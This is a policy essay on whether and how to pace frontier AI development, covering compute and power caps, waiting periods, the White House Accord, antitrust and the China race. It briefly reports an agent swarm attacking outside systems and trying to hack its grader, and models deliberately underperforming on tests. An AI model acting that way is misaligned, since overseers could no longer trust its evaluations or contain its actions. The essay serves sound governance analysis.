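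His own plan would spread access to AI more widely than control over it. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and auction extra computing power, but it would still control the service. Meta also has a commercial reason to object to its rivals' lead, since it has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Fortune, 2026). That doesn't make the argument wrong, but competition among a few giant companies is a weaker check than the essay suggests. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ali writes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold roughly two-thirds of the cloud computing market and warns that they can shut out new competitors. He recommends rules that make them serve all customers on equal terms, much as American lawmakers once regulated the prices of railroads that carried 90% of the country's coal.

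Platformer, a technology newsletter, raised a deeper objection to Zuckerberg's essay, which is that he treats safety as a question of who holds power and neglects whether people can control the systems at all. Competition may not help with that problem. If five independent developers each have a 2% chance of releasing a system that nobody can contain, the chance that at least one of them will is about 10%. Having several developers helps guard against errors that others can correct or avoid copying, but it adds to the danger when a single error is enough to cause disaster.

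### Delay costs lives and growth

If AI speeds up medical research, delaying AI will also delay treatments that would save lives. About 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean about 6 million more deaths. Similarly, if AI added one percentage point to annual economic growth, a one-year delay would leave world output about 1% lower than it would otherwise have been, or more than $1 trillion a year at today's output.

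The reply uses the same arithmetic. With about 8.2 billion people alive, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. That is a low threshold for anyone who takes extinction seriously. But for a catastrophe that killed 100 million people, the delay would have to reduce the chance by 6 percentage points, and for one that killed a million, no reduction would be enough. As in the race models, the answer depends mostly on how bad people think the worst case is.

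How much risk is worth taking also depends on whether the benefit is higher income or longer lives. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, found in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) that if extra income quickly loses its value as people get richer, faster growth justifies very little risk of extinction, but longer lives can justify much more risk.

Someone who wants fast progress may even favour a slower pace now, because an accident could delay the technology longer than an agreement would. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, summarises this idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Narayanan and Kapoor mention nuclear power, whose safety problems caused a backlash that held it back in many countries.

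### Restrictions can protect the companies already ahead

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, an outcome that economists call regulatory capture. Established companies have the most to gain from shaping the rules, and they can afford the lobbyists and lawyers. They can also more easily afford to comply. A requirement that costs $5 million a year takes 10% of revenue at a company that earns $50 million, but only 0.01% at one that earns $50 billion.

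In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, applies this worry to the slowdown that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so its rivals would have to change more than it would. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is probably sincere, but he expects a company to revise its promises when they get in its way.

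Amodei compared his plan for outside evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. Without that threat, he expects evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

Despite his objection, Karpf calls the present race among lightly regulated companies "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes" and wants public authorities to set and enforce the rules. Lawmakers can also exempt small companies. The European Union's AI Act, for example, reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

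Whether a restriction protects the leaders depends on its form. An expensive licence keeps newcomers out, whereas a cap on the most capable models limits the leaders first and gives everyone else time to catch up. This may be one reason a leading company would want other safeguards for its position alongside a cap.

### Ordinary institutions have time to adapt

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to spread as earlier technologies did, over decades and under human control. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from making useful products, and both from the slower process in which people and organisations change how they work. A lab can speed up the invention of new methods without doing much to speed up the other two.

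AI systems improve more slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, an AI system from Google DeepMind, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely let them learn by crashing. Companies also depend on knowledge that their staff have never written down, so each has to do some of its learning itself.

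If this is right, courts, schools and regulators will have time to respond, and emergency controls on AI would do more harm than good. Limiting advanced AI to a few companies would leave many users dependent on the same models, so one flaw could affect them all. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They point to self-driving cars as a case where competition and light regulation worked together. Waymo was cautious and came to lead the industry, while its more aggressive competitor Cruise lost its licence and closed.

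Supporters of competitive development admit that social media fits their argument less well. Time to adapt helps only if governments use it, and although social media spread over many years, regulators responded slowly, partly because its harms are difficult to trace to a particular product.

In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan clarified their position in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed that AI's economic effects were slow but not that its risks were. American growth was then about average and unemployment was below 5%. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that their argument about slow diffusion does not cover deliberate misuse, because a criminal with an AI model does not have to wait for an organisation to change its procedures. Their case on misuse depends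 instead on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do. They also argued that restricting access to the most advanced models would cause only a short delay, because competitors can match those models within months.

The evidence from 2026 supports the economic part of their case better than it supports the idea that progress in the labs will stay gradual. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, reports that AI agents became much more accurate over about two years, but that their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time is much more useful if it always succeeds at the same tasks than if it may fail at any of them. He also estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. Even if AI did that third instantly, engineers would get through at most one and a half times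 as much work unless AI also sped up the rest.

Change has been faster inside the labs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three months inside Anthropic and published its findings in November 2026. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models improved as much on benchmarks in one year as they previously had in about two, and that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic had commissioned the report and redacted the most useful evidence, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel still found it persuasive. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026 he had thought this was most of a decade away.

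Narayanan said in July that language models seemed nowhere near matching the great feats of human scientific creativity. The breakthroughs in mathematics that autumn make this look too pessimistic, although they fit his view that AI is strongest where a computer can check the answer. His point about medicine holds up better. New treatments often need trials that take 10 to 15 years, and a better model does not remove that wait.

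The key issue is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. Narayanan, a leading defender of ordinary institutions, expects that people will still be needed between the tasks that AI does, and he thinks this bottleneck keeps them in control. But in September 2026 he wrote that a full, closed loop of AI building AI could end that control, and that it was arguably a better target for regulation than the amount of training compute.

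### Which arguments oppose coordination itself?

Only the argument about delay is a direct objection to coordinating the pace of development, and it does not apply to sharing safety research or accident reports. The other four arguments are compatible with common rules, as long as no single body directs everything.

| Argument | What it opposes | What it can accept |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersed knowledge | A planner choosing designs and uses | General limits that apply to everyone |
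| Rivals as checks | One company, state or agency in control | Agreements among independent parties |
| Cost of delay | Any rule that slows useful AI | Rules that prevent a longer delay later |
| Protection of incumbents | Rules that leading companies write | Public enforcement, with exemptions for small companies |
| Slow diffusion | Emergency powers and bans on access | Regulation by sector, and preparation for harm |

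The argument against delay is also in tension with the argument that AI will spread slowly. If AI takes decades to spread whatever the labs do, slowing the most advanced models for a year sacrifices few benefits in the meantime. A delay sacrifices much more if the benefits arrive soon after each new model, but then institutions have much less time to adapt than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

### Defensive acceleration and polycentric governance

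In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed an alternative to both a general slowdown and a general race. He called it "d/acc", short for defensive (or decentralised) acceleration. Governments, donors and companies would speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as vaccines, air filters and software with proofs of its security. If defence is easy, people don't need a powerful central authority to keep them safe.

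Cybersecurity offers some support for competitive development. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download many of them. Defenders benefited because they could test their own systems more deeply than an outsider could. But repairs can lag behind discovery. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reported that, according to a public list of flaws found by Anthropic's AI, software maintainers had fixed 217 and had received reports of 4,866 more. Hospitals and small government agencies may be even slower.

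Buterin accepts some central controls. In January 2025 he suggested that, as a last resort, the world should be able to cut its available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large-scale hardware would run only while international bodies kept approving its use. They could refuse approval only for everyone at once, so they could not use this power to favour one country.

Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how communities manage shared resources without a central ruler or private ownership. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described the Swiss village of Törbel, where a 1517 rule let people use the common pasture in summer for only as many cows as they could feed through the winter. A local official fined anyone who broke the rule and kept half the money, which gave him a reason to watch for violations.

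Ostrom called a system polycentric if it has many overlapping, partly independent decision-making centres. Her work on American police showed why these centres may need to differ in size. Small departments generally patrolled their neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones did, while crime laboratories benefited from being larger. In a polycentric system for AI, aviation and medical regulators might supervise its use in their own fields, states might try different laws, and a national agency might handle security threats.

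Such a system can learn from its members' mistakes and has no single point of failure, but it needs many bodies to act together. Kapoor and Narayanan think the United States government has become bad at this because too many people can block a decision, and they suspect this makes unilateral action by the president look attractive. Ostrom's villagers could also see one another's cows, and an overgrazed pasture could usually recover. A training run could be concealed, and recovery would be unlikely if it ended in disaster.

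### Is there a race to the top?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial pressure can lower safety standards, but he believes a responsible company can use competition to raise them, which he calls a "Race to the Top". A company adopts a good practice, attracts staff or customers because of it, and so gives its rivals a reason to copy it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

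The mechanism is plausible, but this account of it comes from the head of the company it portrays favorably. He also acknowledges that a company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, but that by leading it speeds up the whole field.

Safety policies offer a partial test of Amodei's account. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with a policy in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that all three use similar triggers for stricter safeguards. The order of publication fits Amodei's account, but governments were asking companies for such policies in the same period, so we can't tell from the order how much was due to competition.

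Companies can also copy each other's lower standards. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's approach allows it to lower required safeguards if another developer passes a dangerous threshold without them. He also argues that companies invest too little in shared preparation for accidents, because each would bear the full cost while everyone shared the benefit. A race to the top therefore seems most likely for practices that outsiders can see and that attract recruits or customers. It seems less likely for practices that could make a company lose its lead, as Anthropic's withdrawal of its unilateral promises to pause suggests.

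The self-driving industry is better evidence that safety can help a company compete. But Cruise fell behind largely because regulators took away its licence, so that race to the top depended partly on regulation.

### The American government's position

The Trump administration made competition its official strategy in *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025. The plan called for fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres, support for open-weight models and exports of American AI to allies. It also recommended stricter enforcement of export controls against rivals and government testing of advanced models for security risks. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

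The government's actions in 2026 were less hands-off. In June, an executive order invited companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and stated that this was not a licence. The same month, though, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July. *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice.

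On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The accord mentions possible future laws, but Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks cited the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

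## How could the pace of development be limited by agreement?

The White House Accord calls for companies to check their own systems but doesn't limit how quickly they may improve them. A limit on pace must apply to something that the parties can measure and developers can't easily do without. Proposals so far have used five such things.

| What the agreement limits | How it slows progress | Who must take part | Effect of better algorithms |
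|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Caps the size of each training run | Developers and owners of large data centres | Smaller runs reach the same capability |
| Total chips or gigawatts | Caps computing power for training, experiments and services together | Chip makers, data-centre owners and power companies | Each chip or watt achieves more |
| Measured capability | Holds a model back once it passes a danger test | Developers and independent testers | Little direct effect, because the test measures results |
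| Waiting time | Delays the help a new model gives in building its successor | Every frontier developer | Gains from people and older models continue |
| Release | Delays public use and the income from it | Developers and companies that host models | Progress inside the company continues |

Better algorithms let a developer get the same capability from less computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated this gain at about sixfold a year. Suppose the largest training runs also grow fourfold a year. Effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, then grows 24-fold a year, or about 4.6 doublings. If an agreement froze the size of training runs, effective compute would still grow sixfold a year, or about 2.6 doublings. Such a freeze would not stop progress by itself, but it would probably slow progress more than this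 calculation implies, because researchers test many new methods in big experiments.

### A cap on training compute

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of an existing model above 10²³. They would allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations under monitoring. Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s.

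An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that in training. At that rate, sixteen H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unregistered cluster of that size could therefore train a small model in secret but would need years to reach the banned range.

The draft would do much more than slow development. Its ceiling on training compute is only about three times what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, and GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is about 940 times that ceiling. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one at close to the present scale.

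If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, a developer could match GPT-6 Astra in less than four years without exceeding the ceiling. MIRI's researchers therefore also want to ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, and to let a technical body change the thresholds. Enforcing a ban on research is far more intrusive than enforcing a limit on hardware, because a useful idea can fit in a short document. The researchers accept that new methods could weaken the treaty and that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

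A milder treaty could allow effective compute to grow at a chosen rate. If governments wanted it to grow fourfold a year while algorithms improved sixfold, they would have to lower the limit on compute per training run by a third every year. They would also have to estimate algorithmic progress accurately, but companies keep much of the necessary information secret.

### A cap on gigawatts

The investor Albert Wenger has proposed a cap measured in gigawatts. Electricity is a convenient measure because large data centres need grid connections, power stations and cooling equipment, all of which are hard to hide. A cap would also slow the many experiments that researchers do before a big training run, while a limit on single runs would not cover them.

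The effect of a power cap would depend on whether it applied to a site, a company or a country. If the cap were one gigawatt of IT power per site, Amazon's New Carlisle site would already be slightly over it. Amazon could put the next chips somewhere else and link the two sites, so the cap would raise costs without slowing training much. A cap on each company would be harder to avoid, but its drafters would have to decide whether New Carlisle's power counted against Amazon, which owns the site, or Anthropic, which uses it.

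A national cap would close both gaps but create a different problem. A country at its limit would have to choose between training frontier models and every other use of AI chips. A developer that could pay more for power than hospitals or small businesses might keep training at full speed while they went without it. The cap would then reduce the benefits of AI more than it slowed frontier development.

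Chip designers would also get more computation from each watt. If chips became 40% more efficient each year and companies replaced all their old ones, a fixed supply of power would support nearly twice as much computing after two years, even without better algorithms. A cap on the total computing power of chips would avoid this, but inspectors would have to know which chips were in each building.

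### Limits on capability and release

A rule could instead apply to what a model can do. A developer might have to stop, or add safeguards, if tests showed that its model could help someone make a biological weapon or could do most AI research unaided. Better algorithms do not weaken this kind of limit the way they weaken a compute cap, because the rule applies to any model with these abilities, whatever its size.

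The tests are the main difficulty. A developer gets the results only after at least some of the training, when the dangerous model may already exist. Testers can miss an ability that users later bring out with better tools, and a model that recognises a test might perform badly on purpose. Few people outside the companies have the expertise to run the tests. Each company also decides which test results trigger action under its own safety policy, and can change them.

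Compliance with limits on release is easier to check from outside, because the public knows when a product appears. These limits give defenders time to repair software before criminals get a more capable model. They do much less to limit recursive self-improvement, since a company can use an unreleased model in its own research. A long delay could widen the gap between what the companies can do and what everyone else knows they can do. Such a delay would slow development mainly by postponing the income that pays for it.

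### Anthropic's speed limit

Waiting periods would slow recursive self-improvement. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would not use a new frontier model for research on future models until 14 days after its training ended. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called this an experiment and might lengthen the wait. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he had recommended 60 to 90 days.

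How much a waiting period slows development depends on its length. Suppose a company would need 120 days to build its next model using its old one, and a new model doubles the speed of research. If the company can use the new model immediately, building the next one takes 60 days. If it has to wait w days, it works at the old speed during the wait and at double speed afterwards, so the total is w + (120 − w)/2, or 60 + w/2 days.

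| Waiting period | Time to build the next model | Most steps of self-improvement in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | No fixed limit |
| 14 days | 67 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 90 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 105 days | 4 |

In this example, Anthropic's 14-day wait slows development by about a tenth, while a 90-day wait would slow it by more than two-fifths. The limits in the last column apply however fast the models become, because each model must wait before it can contribute to a successor. Under a 14-day rule, a chain in which every model helps to build the next can have at most 26 steps a year. The rule therefore slows development only slightly at today's speed, but would slow it much more if models could build their successors in days.

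A waiting period doesn't limit what people or older models discover in the meantime. It also needs a definition of a new model. Amodei's version covers models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could try to avoid it by releasing a series of updates that are each too small to count. The waiting period has to bind every frontier developer, because a company that ignored it would gain on those that waited. Outsiders could check compliance only with access to a company's internal records.

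The race models would predict the difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days for a company slowing down alone. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He called the delay very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Constantin notes that a day earlier Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

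### The Washington Naval Treaty

Great powers have limited a costly technology race before. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning larger battle fleets they could hardly afford. In November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, finished or under construction. He then named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped as well.

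Five countries signed the resulting treaty on February 6, 1922. It set these limits on the total size of their fleets, in tons:

| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. American codebreakers had read telegrams showing that Japan would accept the lower figure, so Hughes held out for it. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made it harder for them to attack Japan.

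The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the building of battleships. In December 1922 Britain began two that the treaty allowed, and none of the three largest navies began another until 1937. The treaty had no inspectors, but battleships took years to build, in shipyards that foreign attachés could watch.

Construction moved to ships that the treaty restricted less. The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, and navies were soon competing to build cruisers of exactly that size. Some navies also cheated. Italy's Zara-class cruisers were more than 1,000 tons over the limit. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to limit cruiser numbers because Britain and the United States could not agree. The London treaty of 1930 did limit them, and Japan responded with the Mogami class, which carried fifteen 6-inch guns that the navy later replaced with 8-inch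 guns.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Japan to convert unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, and both did. Two of the Japanese conversions, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The treaty had limited the ships that admirals valued most at the time, but carriers later became more important.

Many Japanese officers considered the ratio a humiliation, and their resentment helped to end the treaty. They gained influence as the army and navy came to dominate politics in the 1930s. Japan demanded equality, did not get it and announced its withdrawal in December 1934. The limits expired at the end of 1936. The next year Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the size the treaty had allowed.

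Like the battleships limited by the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, large data centres are expensive, slow to build and visible. If an agreement limited only hardware, talent and money would move to algorithmic research, much as naval competition moved to cruisers and carriers. Agreeing on ratios would also be difficult. Freezing current shares of the world's AI compute would leave the United States with about seven times as much as China, a far more unequal ratio than the one Japan rejected. Equal limits would require the United States to give up most of its advantage. Even so, the naval treaty saved its members a great deal of money and held for nearly 15 years, which would be a very long time in AI.

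### From the July statement to the September plan

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that eventually had 1,171 signatures. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research and that each was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like the labs to start designing these tools before the government got involved.

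Amodei went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems, including some at the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

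He thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argued that studying current models for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His company's later measures would produce a much shorter delay. In the example above, a 14-day wait adds a week to each new model, so gaining a year would take more than 50 models.

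His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law required it.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could check compliance.

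The heads of rival companies endorsed the essay within nine hours. According to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after publication, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed early in the afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct that evening. Altman also said OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). None of them committed to a particular speed. Hassabis said the details still needed work, and Berkowitz noted that the companies had yet to agree on what "slow" meant.

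### The White House Accord and the November principles

The White House Accord of September 29 dealt with internal control. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it breaks into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
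3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. These layers resemble banks' risk management and could catch a careless training run. But the accord creates no new legal requirements and has no penalties or common threshold at which a company must stop, so a company could comply fully and still develop AI as fast as it liked.

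On November 30, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which asks Congress for binding rules. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) lists Amodei's principles. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models. All frontier companies would admit embedded evaluators. A speed limit, possibly in the form of a waiting period, would prevent full recursive self-improvement, and another rule would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

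The second principle is the most forceful. Amodei wants the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as commercial releases, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he had already called in June for mandatory testing. The fifth principle is the vaguest because it includes neither a rate nor a way to measure one.

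By then, Anthropic had on its own paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse, and was moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security. The Straits Times reports that the company used the delay in training to help find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, and he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

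These costs partly meet a challenge from David Sacks, who in September dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. But Amodei says nobody should treat self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single company that defects can endanger the public.

Congress may be more receptive after Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, has called AI a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation that passes. Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

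### The antitrust obstacle

American law makes it risky for companies to agree to slow development. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and a classic example is an agreement among rivals to produce less. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price and argued that competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court replied that this argument should be made to Congress.

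On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying users of AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They hope to represent subscribers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow progress below what competition would produce, making subscriptions worth less. The plaintiffs cite the public endorsements of September 12 and trace the alleged coordination to the July statement.

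The plaintiffs in the antitrust lawsuit do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). To win, they will have to show that the companies made an agreement, rather than merely expressing similar opinions in public. That looks difficult to prove from a few posts, none of which named a speed or a date. A signed agreement to limit training runs would be much easier to challenge in court.

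Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them, with a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to work on safety. Both can be right. Companies can usually share accident reports or testing methods without reducing output, but a joint limit on capabilities is much closer to what antitrust law forbids.

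In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published experts' answers on the subject in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable, because an exemption for safety talks could also protect agreements to fix prices or keep newcomers out. But guidance would leave private plaintiffs free to sue. A law that set the pace of development would avoid most of the difficulty, because companies could obey it without making an agreement with one another.

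### What existing laws require

Four jurisdictions already have binding rules for frontier developers.

| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
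| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Independent audits of large frontier developers every year from 2028 |

None of these laws directly limits how fast AI can be developed. They can slow a developer indirectly, because testing and audits take time and a published promise is harder to abandon quietly. The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its fines reach $1 million for a first violation. That is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, so the fine alone would hardly stop a company that expected to gain months on a rival.

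The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could therefore delay a release in Europe, but it can't easily stop an American company from training a model in the United States and using it there for research.

Algorithmic gains can also weaken an existing legal threshold. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer can reach the same capability a year later with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the threshold. Lawmakers can lower the threshold, but they would have to keep lowering it as efficiency improves.

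### Proposed bans

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further than any of these laws. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

A ban avoids having to choose a safe speed, but someone still has to define what it covers. If the bill defines precursor traits broadly, it may forbid systems that people already use. *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) makes this objection. If the bill defines them narrowly, a developer may come very close to superintelligence without breaking the law. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.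 This ban resembles Amodei's speed limit, except that Amodei would let AI help with research after a wait.

*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the Team Human campaign as a public movement. Because an American ban would not bind other countries, the campaign demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

The most common objection to pacing is that Chinese developers would continue while American ones waited. Berkowitz observed in September that nobody in China seemed to be having the same second thoughts. Amodei accepts part of the objection. He wrote that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows, or projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them.

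If the two sides develop independently, a leader that is L months ahead and slows to a fraction r of its rival's speed loses its lead after L/(1 − r) months. With a six-month lead, American companies could work at two-thirds of Chinese speed for 18 months, or at half of Chinese speed for a year, before losing it. If Goujon and colleagues are right that the two sides' models are already equal, American companies have no lead to use up.

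Chinese developers learn from American publications and products, and some train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy, so they would probably slow down somewhat too. They would be less affected once they had caught up and had to make their own discoveries.

Amodei proposes protecting the United States' lead while slowing down. His November essay calls for strict controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, blocking Chinese access to foreign data centres over the internet, and better protection against theft and distillation. If these measures worked, the United States could slow down for longer without losing its lead. They might also convince Chinese leaders that limits on pace were a way to keep China behind, which would make a joint limit harder to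 negotiate.

Some limits require more sacrifice than others. A 14-day wait uses up very little of a six-month lead, but the MIRI ceiling would be reckless for one country to adopt alone, so MIRI's draft starts from an agreement between the United States and China. ABC News reports that Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. He thinks a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible, while joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He argues that two countries would give up little strategic advantage if both slowed from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compares this to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

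## How could anyone check that limits are being kept?

Cold War treaties could cap missiles because each side could count the other's. A limit on AI development similarly needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others are keeping the agreement. A state or company that can't tell whether its rivals are complying has little reason to hold back.

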